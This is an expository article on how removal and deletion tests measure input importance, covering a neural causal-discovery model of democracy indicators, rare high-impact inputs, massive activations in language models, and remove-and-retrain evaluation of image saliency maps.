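Deleting a contribution $f$ that averages zero raises the squared error by $\mathbb{E}[f^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[ef]$, where $e$ is the full model's error (this is the removal formula from the two-input example). If the model has learned the true relation, the increase equals the variance of $f$.

The test statistic then depends on the same quantity. Let the contribution have standard deviation $s$, the error have standard deviation $\sigma$, and the evaluation set have $n$ independent cases. Each loss difference is $f^2 + 2ef$. When the contribution is small, the second part causes most of the variation, so the standard deviation of the differences is about $2\sigma s$. Dividing their mean by their standard error gives

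$$\mathrm{DM} \approx \frac{s^2}{2\sigma s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}\,s$$

All the sources for one target share the same $n$ and $\sigma$, so in an accurate model the test would rank them in the same order as NAVAR's causal score, $s$.

Two redundant inputs can therefore both pass the test. Suppose two indicators are identical, each with variance 1, and the model gives each a coefficient of 0.3. Deleting either contribution raises the squared error by 0.09. With an error variance of 0.2 and 695 independent cases, the exact calculation for normal variables gives a statistic of about 8, so both links count as forecast-necessary. But if the analyst dropped one indicator and refitted the model, the other would get a coefficient of 0.6 and the forecasts would be just as good.

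Kuskova and colleagues interpret equal protection's pass as showing that the model cannot recover this contribution once it is removed. Their procedure cannot show this because it does not refit the model after the removal. With refitting, the other 15 indicators, including past values of suffrage itself, might supply the same information.

Even a constant contribution could pass the test. The test sets a contribution to zero instead of to its average, and NAVAR contributions need not average zero because the intercept $\beta_i$ can make up the difference. A contribution that always equals 0.1 has a score of zero and contains no information, but deleting it would lower every forecast by 0.1 and, if the forecasts were right on average, raise the mean squared error by 0.01. The penalty discourages such constants, and subtracting the average before the deletion would prevent them from passing.

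### What a fail means

Kuskova and colleagues attribute a failed forecast test mainly to redundancy. They argue that deleting equal access does little harm because correlated indicators can substitute for it. But the other contributions in a fixed additive model cannot compensate for a deleted input, just as they cannot compensate for a permuted one. If equal access were merely redundant in an otherwise accurate model, deleting it would raise the mean squared error by the full variance of its contribution.

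The error can stay almost unchanged only if the contribution hardly varies in the held-out years, or if the outcome term $2\,\mathbb{E}[ef]$ is negative and nearly cancels the variance. A negative outcome term means the contribution is too large for the new data, perhaps because the model overfitted or the relation changed after 2019. If the score for equal access is a standard deviation, its square is 0.000042, about 16 times the reported rise in loss. In that case, the contribution either varied less after 2019 or fitted the new outcomes poorly. Neither explanation would show that another indicator carries the same information.

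A fail is still useful because it identifies a contribution that this model could drop without losing accuracy. But several links that fail separately may not be safe to drop together. Suppose again that two indicators are identical copies with variance 1. The best total coefficient on the held-out data is 0.15, but the model has learned 0.1 for each, or 0.2 in total. Deleting one leaves 0.1, which is as far from 0.15 as 0.2 was, so the error does not change and both links fail. Deleting both raises the squared error by 0.02. Identical inputs can therefore both pass or both fail, depending on how well their total contribution fits the new data.

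Kuskova and colleagues note that the significance test may be slightly conservative because the smaller model is a special case of the full one. They suggest the Clark–West correction, which allows for the noise that an unnecessary estimated term adds to the full model's forecasts. The correction would make real but weak contributions easier to detect, but a duplicate would still pass. The test also treats countries as independent. A shock that hits many countries in the same year, as the pandemic did in 2020, would make their forecast errors similar, and the 695 country-years would then contain less evidence than the test assumes.

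### The follow-up with 396 links

In September 2026 the same three researchers applied the test to a longer history in *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data* (Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova, 2026), which uses 23 variables for 113 countries from 1900 to 2001. The variables include V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, the strength of civil society, the rule of law, literacy, GDP per capita and protest campaigns. Five variables, such as mean temperature and distance to a natural harbour, hardly change within a country, so the model uses them as sources but does not forecast them. This gives 23 sources and 18 targets, or 396 links excluding each target's link to itself.

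Of these, 160 passed the deletion test. Coppedge and colleagues then separated large effects from small ones by fitting a mixture of two normal distributions to the logarithms of the 160 average loss differences. The two distributions cross at 0.00055, and they call the 84 links above that point dominant. The effects of these links are far larger than those in the suffrage example. The threshold is about 30 times the loss difference for equal protection, and the largest average difference is 0.037.

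The link from electoral democracy to nonviolent campaigns has the largest score of all, 0.147, but it failed the forecast test. Coppedge and colleagues again point to correlated predictors, but these cannot explain the failure here either. If this contribution had been accurate on the evaluation cases, removing it would have raised the squared error by about 0.022, or 40 times the threshold for a dominant link. Either the contribution did not improve the forecasts much in those cases, or the loss differences varied too much for the test to detect the improvement.

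Noise is a plausible reason, since campaigns are episodic and a few cases could account for most of the loss. A link can fail the Diebold–Mariano test even when its average loss difference is above the threshold for a dominant link. This happened to the link in the opposite direction, from nonviolent campaigns to electoral democracy, in two of the five training runs that Coppedge and colleagues did with different random seeds.

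Some results also varied across the five training runs. The number of links that passed was stable, at 156 to 167, but the number of dominant links ranged from 59 to 84, with the most in the run behind the main results. Only 49 links were dominant in every run. The scores of the main links varied by as much as 0.004 between runs, while the gap between equal protection and equal access in the scores for suffrage is only 0.0009. This comparison is rough because the main links' scores are several times larger than those for suffrage.

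### Overlap between training and evaluation

Coppedge and colleagues disclose that some of the evaluation cases come from the period used to train the model. They evaluate links on the last fifth of the pooled cases, but held out only the last tenth from training. If both shares are counted from the end of the same list, the model trained on about half of the evaluation cases, and the other half helped determine which version of the model to keep.

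They argue that the comparison still isolates each link, because the full and reduced forecasts use the same weights and the same cases. However, training makes a pass more likely. By the same reasoning as for ridge regression, $2\,\mathbb{E}[ef] = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}|f|$ when the penalised fit is at its optimum, so deleting the contribution raises the training error by

$$\mathbb{E}[f^2] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}|f|$$

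Both terms are positive for any nonzero contribution, whether or not it would help on new data. The formula ignores the smaller effects of weight decay, dropout and early stopping. With $\lambda$ set to 0.15, as in the study, it gives a rise of about 0.0013 for a normally distributed contribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. That rise is more than twice the threshold for a dominant link, so a useless contribution of that size could look important on the training cases.

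Coppedge and colleagues report that they repeated the analysis on data from strictly after the training period, and that every principal finding persisted while only links they already considered provisional dropped out. But the appendix they cite for this describes the five training runs, all evaluated on the same cases, and gives no separate figures for later data. They also removed up to five final years per country, 485 country-years in total, before any training. They state that they used these years nowhere in the analysis, so the years would make a clean test set.

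### A linear comparison that does refit

The follow-up includes a form of removal with refitting, but only for a linear model. Coppedge and colleagues fit a linear autoregression to the same 23 variables and test whether the coefficients on all eight lags of a source are zero. The classical F-test compares the fit of two least-squares models, one with the source and one refitted without it. A robust version tests the same coefficients but allows the error variance to differ between cases.

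| Link | Causal score in NAVAR | Dominant in how many of 5 runs | Linear p-value, classical | Linear p-value, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society → electoral democracy | 0.073 | 5 | <0.0001 | 0.004 |
| Literacy → electoral democracy | 0.040 | 4 | <0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Rule of law → electoral democracy | 0.039 | 5 | 0.002 | 0.054 |
| GDP per capita → electoral democracy | 0.033 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
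| Nonviolent campaigns → electoral democracy | 0.030 | 3 | <0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Electoral democracy → civil society | 0.047 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Electoral democracy → rule of law | 0.022 | 5 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

The link from civil society to electoral democracy is the best-supported result in the table because it does well on every measure. The links from electoral democracy to civil society and the rule of law are dominant in all five NAVAR runs, but there is no evidence for them in the linear tests. The link involving nonviolent campaigns is the least stable in NAVAR but has the smallest robust p-value in the linear model.

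Coppedge and colleagues attribute such disagreements to the shape of the relation. They argue that a single linear coefficient misses an effect that is strong in some countries and weak in others because it averages the two. NAVAR does forecast better, with a squared error of 0.203 against 0.227 for the best linear model, so nonlinearity probably matters somewhere. But the two tests also remove a source differently, and only the linear test allows the other variables to take over its role. If past values of civil society and the other variables can replace electoral democracy's contribution, the link would pass the NAVAR test and fail the linear one even if every relation were linear.

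Applying the deletion test to the linear model, or refitting NAVAR without these feedback links, would distinguish between the two explanations. The paper includes neither test, so it does not show that a model refitted without the links would forecast worse.

### Why the studies do not refit, and what refitting would add

Bussmann and colleagues designed NAVAR to avoid refitting. Earlier neural methods trained one network with a series and another without it, which takes a lot of computation when there are many series. With 100 genes, for example, there are 9,900 possible links. Kuskova and colleagues also call deletion efficient, and consider it appropriate because the additive structure isolates each contribution. They list the lack of retraining among their limitations and acknowledge that the rest of the model might adapt if retrained.

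Computing time is a weak reason not to refit NAVAR once for each of the 240 links in the democracy panel. *From Causal Discovery to Dynamic Causal Inference in Neural Time Series* (Zaytsev, Kuskova and Coppedge, 2026) reports that training the model takes two to three minutes on a single graphics processor, so 240 refits would take 8 to 12 hours.

A faster design needs only 16 refits, each with one source removed from the whole model. Each refitted model forecasts the other 15 targets without that source, so one run tests 15 links. The test is exact if the equations for different targets share no parameters, and approximate if they share a hidden layer, as they do in the original NAVAR. Sixteen runs would take less than an hour, so the analyst could repeat them with several random seeds.

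The refitted losses would estimate how much of each contribution the other predictors cannot replace. Comparing them with the deletion losses would show which links passed the deletion test only because the other contributions stayed fixed. Removing related indicators together, such as equal protection and equal access, would show whether the forecast needs at least one of them.

Refitting would probably not settle the suffrage example. Two networks trained on the same data with different seeds usually have different errors, and that variation could easily hide a difference of 0.003%. The analyst could average the forecasts of several networks before comparing losses, as Paillard and colleagues recommend for other flexible models. Even then, the most useful result might be an upper limit showing that the loss from dropping equal protection is too small to matter. The larger effects in the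 follow-up are better candidates for a refitting test.

### Dropping 74 links at once

Zaytsev and colleagues provide some evidence on removing many links together. They use the scores from NAVAR to build a second model of the same 16 indicators in 139 countries:

$$\mathbf{x}_t = (\mathbf{G} + \mathbf{I})\,\mathbf{\Lambda}(t)\,\mathbf{x}_{t-1} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t$$

The matrix $\mathbf{G}$ contains the weights of the links between indicators, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, which links each indicator to its own past. $\mathbf{\Lambda}(t)$ holds one number per indicator, which scales that indicator's overall influence and can change over time.

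Forecast error was measured with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the actual outcome. The average error was 0.01323 with all 240 links and 0.01311, about 1% lower, after forecast-based screening removed 74 of them. Those 74 links were therefore dispensable as a group in this model, which testing them one at a time could not have shown. If the screening used the same years as the final comparison, some of the improvement may come from choosing links that happened to suit those years.

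When Zaytsev and colleagues replaced the 166 remaining links with the same number taken from a linear autoregression, the error rose to 0.01502, 14.5% above that of the screened version. The linear model may have selected worse links, but it also supplied different weights, and the comparison does not separate these two effects.

In their appendix, Zaytsev and colleagues describe re-estimating this second model after removing each link, which is closer to refitting than the deletion test in NAVAR. But only the numbers in $\mathbf{\Lambda}(t)$ can adjust, and each one scales all the effects of one indicator together. Without the link from equal protection to suffrage, the model cannot strengthen the link from equal access to suffrage without also strengthening every other effect of equal access. A link can therefore seem necessary in this test even when a fully refitted model could make up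 for its loss.

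## Rare inputs with large effects

The tests on democracy indicators averaged the loss over hundreds of country-years. Averaging does little harm when an input has about the same effect in every case. But when an input is rare and has a large effect, like the open-window sensor, its apparent importance depends on how the analyst averages.

Suppose one input adds 30 to the prediction in one case per thousand and otherwise adds nothing. A second input adds or subtracts 0.95 in every case, with equal probability.

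| Score | Rare input | Steady input |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute contribution | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Variance of the contribution | 0.899 | 0.903 |
| Largest absolute contribution | 30 | 0.95 |

The mean absolute contribution puts the steady input far ahead, the variance makes the two almost equal, and the maximum puts the rare input far ahead. All three belong to one family of averages. For the rare input,

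$$\big(\mathbb{E}|f|^p\big)^{1/p} = 30 \times 0.001^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, this measure is the mean absolute contribution, 0.03. With $p = 2$, the measure is 0.949, nearly the same as the standard deviation, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum of 30. For the steady input, it is 0.95 for every $p$.

How much each input appears to matter also depends on the loss function. If both contributions are correct and the model makes no other errors, deleting either one raises the mean squared error by about 0.90. The mean absolute error rises by 0.95 without the steady input but by only 0.03 without the rare one.

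These three numbers (0.03, 0.899 and 30) stay the same whether or not another input also signals the rare event. Suppose the rare input is a window sensor and a second sensor watches the same window. If the second sensor goes off in exactly the same cases, a model refitted without the first loses nothing. If it misses one event in ten, the refitting loss is 0.09. If it catches every event but also gives a false alarm in one quiet case per thousand, it is right 99.9% of the time, but half of its alarms are false and the loss is 0.45, half of the contribution's variance.

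### A rare risk factor in a mortality model

The usual way to rank inputs by their SHAP values is still to use the mean absolute value, according to *φ-Table* (2025). This measure ranks the rare input lowest.

Ranking inputs by average importance can hide large effects on individual predictions. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a tree-based model to predict mortality from 79 features of 14,407 people, and computed SHAP values for each person. Blood protein had low importance on average but a very large effect on the predicted risk of some people. *Seeing the forest for the trees* (2020), an account of the published version by the University of Washington's Allen School, lists high blood protein among several rare risk factors of this kind.

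Lundberg and colleagues point out that a single score mixes the size of an effect with how common it is. Plotting every person's SHAP value separates the two, because a rare risk factor appears as a few points far from a dense cluster near zero. A doctor might want to know about those few patients even if the feature hardly matters for the rest.

The plot cannot show whether other blood tests identify the same patients. To find out, the analyst would have to refit the model without blood protein and compare the two models' errors among people with high readings. An average over all 14,407 people would mostly reflect those with normal readings.

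### Response curves

A single score also does not show the shape of an effect. In the companion paper to their democracy study, Kuskova and colleagues simulated data in which a series $X$ influences the next value of another series $Y$. In the four versions, the effect was linear, started only beyond a threshold, leveled off at high values, or changed sign. They trained NAVAR, the additive model from the democracy study, 15 times on each version.

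| Effect of $X$ on $Y$ | Mean score | Standard deviation | Range over 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.626 | 0.015 | 0.601–0.664 |
| Threshold | 0.632 | 0.015 | 0.605–0.668 |
| Sign-changing | 0.634 | 0.017 | 0.610–0.670 |
| Saturating | 0.650 | 0.011 | 0.630–0.675 |

The ranges overlap so much that nobody could infer the shape from the score. They match closely partly because Kuskova and colleagues chose effects of comparable overall strength. The experiment therefore shows that very different effects can have the same score, but not how often this happens in real data.

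They propose replacing the score with a response curve. To find its height at a value $x$, the analyst sets every lag of the source series to $x$, leaves the other series alone, recomputes each forecast, and averages the change. In an additive model the other contributions cancel, which leaves

$$\hat g(x) = f(x, \dots, x) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

The curve is thus the contribution shifted by a constant. In the simulations, the curves recovered all four shapes. For example, the threshold curve was flat around zero and then rose sharply.

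For the democracy indicators, they drew curves for four sources used to forecast clean elections. Judicial constraints and freedom of association scored about 0.1, while freedom of expression and legislative constraints scored about 0.2. Judicial constraints had almost no effect at low levels and a strong positive effect above a moderate level. The effect of legislative constraints rose by a sizeable amount from low to moderate levels and changed little after that.

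Kuskova and colleagues also drew separate curves for countries with low, medium and high past values of clean elections, and interpreted the differences as dependence on the political regime. But NAVAR cannot represent interactions between series, so splitting the countries by another variable changes only the average $\mathbb{E}[f]$, which moves the curve up or down without changing its shape.

For the rare input in the example, a response curve would show 0 when the event is absent and 30 when it is present. This is more informative than any of the three scores if the analyst also reports the number of cases at each point. The estimate at the rare end can be poor, and Kuskova and colleagues warn that their curves may be noisy where data are sparse. Their simulated series included random jumps in about 15% of steps to give the model enough extreme values, far more than a one-in-a-thousand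 event would provide.

A response curve, like a magnitude score, does not use the actual outcomes, so finding out whether the forecast needs the input still requires a removal test.

### Testing for a rare effect

Removal tests can miss the effect of a rare input. If an event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases on average, a random test set of 1,000 cases has a probability of $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, of containing no events. Deleting or shuffling the rare input then changes no predictions, so the measured loss in performance is zero.

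One event in the test set is usually not enough either. Suppose the model's other errors have variance 1. Deleting the contribution raises the squared error by about 900 in that one case and does not change it in the other 999. The average rise is 0.9, which is correct, but its standard error is also 0.9. With $k$ events, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is about $\sqrt{k}$, so it exceeds the 5% threshold of 1.64 only when there are at least three events. The chance of three or more events in 1,000 cases is 8%.

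The same test gives a statistic of about 15 for the steady input. Deleting either input raises the expected squared error by 0.90, yet the test would almost always detect the increase for the steady input and almost always miss it for the rare one. The analyst would need about 6,300 cases to have a 95% chance of at least three events.

Averaging can also make a large effect look trivial. If the other errors have variance 100, deleting the rare input raises the mean squared error from 100 to 100.9, an increase of less than 1%, but among the event cases it raises the error from 100 to 1,000.

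One remedy is to compute the loss separately on the event cases. The analyst should select these cases by the input, not the outcome, since a test restricted to extreme outcomes would favour a model that always predicts extremes. For permutation importance, the replacement values must come from the whole data set, because the event cases all share the same value and shuffling it among them changes nothing.

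The ordinary cases still need checking. The second window sensor gives as many false alarms as true ones, so a model refitted on that sensor alone adds about 15 at every alarm. That is 15 too low when the window is open and 15 too high when it is shut, and the squared error rises by 225 in each case. A test on only the event cases, when the window is open, would miss half of the total increase in error.

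A stratified test set covers both kinds of case by including more events than a random sample would. With 200 event cases and 800 ordinary ones, the average loss in the original population is

$$0.001 \times (\text{mean loss on event cases}) + 0.999 \times (\text{mean loss on ordinary cases})$$

When the rare input is deleted, this again gives a rise of 0.9, but the standard error falls from 0.9 to about 0.004. Without the weights, the estimated rise would be 180, which would be correct if the event happened in one case out of five. The analyst has to search about 200,000 cases to find 200 events, but needs to measure the outcome in only 1,000 of them. Refitting tests also need enough events in the training data, since a model cannot learn how well one sensor replaces another from two or three examples.

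Reporting maxima takes much less work. A contribution to *The Upper Rhine Artificial Intelligence Symposium UR-AI 2021* proposes the scores Max SHAP and Max Main Effect, which rank a feature by its largest effect instead of its average one. For two features in the data, the error rate was low within an interval of values and very high outside it. The scores ranked both features highly, as intended, but for one of them the pattern was based on a rather small number of errors.

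Any maximum is unstable because it can depend on a single case, including one with a mistyped value, and it tends to grow with the size of the sample. In the worked example, the maximum would be zero in 37% of random samples of 1,000 cases and 30 in the rest. Reporting the typical size of the effect when it occurs alongside its frequency, here 30 and 0.001, is more stable and shows how many cases the number is based on.

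### Massive activations in language models

The rare input in the example is zero in almost every case. Some components of language models are rare in that there are only a handful of them among thousands, but they are present in every text with nearly the same huge value.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by a list of numbers called a hidden state, and each layer adds to those numbers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call one of these numbers a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median.

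In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations for a short sentence qualified. They belonged to the first token and to the first full stop or line break, and always occupied the same two places in a token's list of activations. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, while the median activation had a size of about 0.2.

Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations at the layer where they first appear and ran the rest of the model as usual. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely tokens.

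Setting the four massive activations to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five sets of questions from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their means instead left perplexity at 5.47 and changed accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

In an accurate additive model, setting a contribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ to zero raises the squared error by $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, but setting it to its mean raises the error by only $\sigma^2$. For the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, $\sigma^2$ is 0.3% of $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations work as biases, which are constants like the intercept in a regression. The model needs the constant but not any information about the text that the small variations might contain.

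However, a language model is not additive, and the formula cannot fully explain the result. A standard deviation of 141 is small compared with 2,557, but it is hundreds of times larger than that of an ordinary activation. A variance score would therefore also rank the massive activation first, even though removing its variation did not hurt the model's performance.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe a mechanism that accounts for this. Before each layer reads a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ with $d$ numbers, the model rescales it to a fixed length:

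$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\mathbf{h}}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}$$

The massive activations make up nearly all of the length, and they keep almost the same ratio to one another. If all of them grow by 5%, the length grows by 5% too, and the rescaled values hardly change. Setting them to zero removes most of the length, so the ordinary activations, which the rescaling normally shrinks almost to nothing, become much larger. Later layers then receive a vector unlike any in training.

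Those layers normally use the near-constant vector as an attention sink, a token to which many attention heads give most of their weight regardless of its meaning. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed the part of a layer's output that creates the massive activations at the first token, and the attention sinks disappeared.

It is less clear how later layers use the massive values themselves. According to *Which the Eye Fears* (2026), every layer keeps adding a little to them, but the weights that read the hidden state are largely insensitive to them. Even then, zeroing them could be destructive, because they set the scale of everything else.

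Zeroing does not ruin every model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models. The table gives some of the resulting perplexities on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
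| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Owen and colleagues found nothing that clearly distinguishes the models that collapse from those that do not. All of these models contain activations that meet the same definition of massive, so size alone does not predict how much damage zeroing them causes.

### Training models without massive activations

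A model trained under different conditions might manage without massive activations, even where setting them to zero in an already trained model is disastrous. Training such a model is the counterpart of removing an input and refitting the predictor. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, with and without extra learnable parameters that give each attention head an explicit bias. The version with these parameters performed as well as the standard one and developed no massive activations.

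*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) restates this as a general result, but later experiments are more mixed. Owen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model and report that explicit biases are ineffective in some cases but worked better when combined with a method that rescales the weights. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel that could have held a constant. The models still developed a new massive activation on the first token, smaller than usual but more concentrated there.

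Changing the rescaling step had a much stronger effect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. In the standard design, the largest activation reached 3,818 and perplexity was 10.1. Adding a step that rescaled each block's output reduced the largest activation to 520, with a perplexity of 9.8. Two other designs reduced it to 153 and 92, both with a perplexity of 10.0. Attention sinks still appeared in all three modified designs, so these models formed them in another way.

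The size of an activation was also a poor guide to its usefulness in the standard design. Training without weight decay, which normally keeps weights small, more than tripled the largest activation, to 12,275, and perplexity worsened to 10.4. Doubling the training text roughly halved the largest activation and improved perplexity to 9.5.

Perplexity may not capture everything that massive activations do. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that these activations protect a network against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input chosen to alter the prediction. In a small GPT model, zeroing the four largest activations cut the share of predictions that survived an attack from 59% to 2%, while zeroing four random activations cut it only to 57%.

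This comparison matches the number of activations but not the size of the disturbance. Zeroing the largest four also cut ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, and a model that damaged could be fragile for many reasons. Setting the activations to their means would be a better test. Fahradyan and colleagues argue that a large value protects the model by keeping a hidden state far from the points where the network's units switch on or off. A constant of the same size would do this too, so their theory predicts that robustness should survive mean replacement. The theory also gives a reason to test the redesigned 7-billion-parameter models under attack, because models with equal perplexity on ordinary text could still differ in robustness.

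## Pixels in image classifiers: removing inputs and retraining

Few researchers have the resources to retrain a large language model to test one component, but image classifiers are small enough that researchers have retrained thousands of them to test saliency maps. These maps score each pixel of an image by its importance to a classifier's decision.

The simplest saliency map scores each pixel by the gradient of the predicted class's output with respect to that pixel. Many maps use the size of this gradient or a refinement of it, so they are magnitude scores. A bright spot shows where the classifier is sensitive, but not whether a classifier needs those pixels.

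### Why single pixels are replaceable

Neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface in the same light, so their values are close. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* reports a correlation of 0.89 between pixels that share an edge and 0.82 between diagonal neighbours. A single neighbour that shares an edge therefore accounts for 79% (0.89²) of a pixel's variance, and most pixels have eight neighbours.

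The gradient can be high even in a part of the image with no useful content. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) found this in artificial images made of blocks, only some of which help to identify the class. The gradients sometimes highlighted an uninformative top block because the top block was informative in other images in the data set.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured how much the pixels left around a deleted pixel matter. They deleted either randomly scattered pixels or one random rectangle of pixels from photographs of 200 bird species, then trained a network on the altered photographs.

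| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Even when 90% of the pixels are removed at random, a missing pixel still has at least one remaining neighbour 57% of the time. Removing a rectangle also removes all the neighbours of the pixels inside it. Location also matters, because a rectangle covering 90% of a photograph always includes the centre, where the bird usually is.

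### Remove and retrain

The standard retraining test for saliency maps is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. (Sara Hooker is not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.)

1. Train a classifier and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring share of the pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
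3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Do the same with pixels chosen at random. A good map should lower accuracy more than random choice does.

Hooker and colleagues used three data sets: ImageNet, with 1.3 million training images, and the smaller Birdsnap and Food 101. They tested 18 methods of ranking pixels, removing the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. This made 540 altered data sets, and they trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. The table gives the average accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels.

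| Pixels removed by | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random choice | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge filter that ignores the classifier | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
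| VarGrad | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

The three basic methods did worse than random choice. Hooker and colleagues say this held at every removal level, but in their results guided backpropagation was slightly ahead of random at 10%. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, did no better. On Food 101, removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad scored highest lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

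SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random choice by a wide margin. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance across the noisy copies. Squaring alone, which makes the ranking of a single map depend only on the size of the scores, did slightly better than random.

### Lost information and unfamiliar images

Earlier tests altered the test images but kept the original classifier, so a drop in accuracy could mean either that the classifier had lost information it needed or that the unfamiliar grey speckles had confused it. With 90% of the ImageNet pixels removed at random, the original classifier's accuracy was 0.5%, while that of a classifier retrained on such images was 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original classifier could not use it.

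Retraining separates the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar grey pixels, because the new classifier is trained on images with grey pixels and learns to ignore them. It also learns to get more out of the pixels that remain, so the 63-point gap does not measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows the second effect. A linear model predicts a label from 16 inputs, only four of which contain any signal. When they removed the other twelve first, the fixed model's accuracy fell quickly, but retrained models lost no accuracy until they began to lose informative inputs. Hooker and colleagues treat the fixed model's drop as misleading, but that model did rely on the twelve inputs. All 16 share a source of noise, and the least-squares solution uses the twelve to subtract it from the other four. A retrained model can do without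 the twelve because it can cancel the noise using the four informative inputs alone.

Tests without retraining are still common, and their results can be hard to interpret. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tests saliency maps for a leaf disease classifier by deleting pixels and tracking the classifier's confidence. A smaller area under the confidence curve means that confidence falls faster. The area was 0.356 and 0.340 for two saliency methods but 0.225 for random deletion, so the random pixels seemed to matter more. *AgroVisNet* attributes this to evidence being spread over the whole leaf, so that plenty of useful texture remains after a compact region is deleted. That is plausible, but random deletion also disturbs the texture everywhere, and without retraining nobody can tell how much of the fall in confidence comes from that disturbance.

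### The retrained classifier is a different model

The objection to refitting a forest also applies to ROAR, because it tests the accuracy of a retrained classifier while the saliency map describes the original one. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR mainly indicates how well a method finds the key features of the data set.

Hooker and colleagues anticipated this objection and argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original classifier too. If accuracy does not fall, either those pixels were not useful to the original classifier or other pixels contain the same information. They accept that accuracy under ROAR may not fall until every redundant copy is removed, so they test several removal levels.

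The second half of this reply is right, but the first half is doubtful. In the bird experiment, a random rectangle cut accuracy to 5.3% although it was chosen without using any classifier. Song and colleagues also give a proof using an image of two independent pixels whose label always equals the first pixel. Suppose a saliency map ranks the first pixel highest for one classifier and the second pixel highest for another. Changing the map to always rank the first pixel highest gives the best possible ROAR score, but the map then contains no information about which classifier it describes.

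Something similar happened when Song and colleagues blurred real saliency maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the classifier, but retrained accuracy fell in 76 of 81 comparisons, so ROAR rated the blurred maps as better. Blurring merges scattered high scores into patches, so neighbouring pixels are removed together. For the unblurred maps, a simple measure of the removed pixels' scatter explained between 82% and 95% of the variance in retrained accuracy across methods.

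This may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove pixels spread more widely over the image. Outperforming random removal would have been much harder if the random baseline had removed rectangles instead of scattered pixels.

### Why the basic methods lost to random choice

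Random choice also scatters the pixels it removes, so scattering alone cannot explain why the basic methods did worse. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, point to the sign of the scores. A pixel that counts against the predicted class gets a negative score, and ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so strongly negative pixels stay in the image.

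Suppose a wheel is evidence for both "car" and "truck", but more for "truck". ROAR removes the wheel's pixels from photographs of trucks, where they score high, but leaves them in photographs of cars, where they score negative. A visible wheel then always indicates a car, which makes it a better clue for the retrained classifier than it was for the original. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this for features that several classes share.

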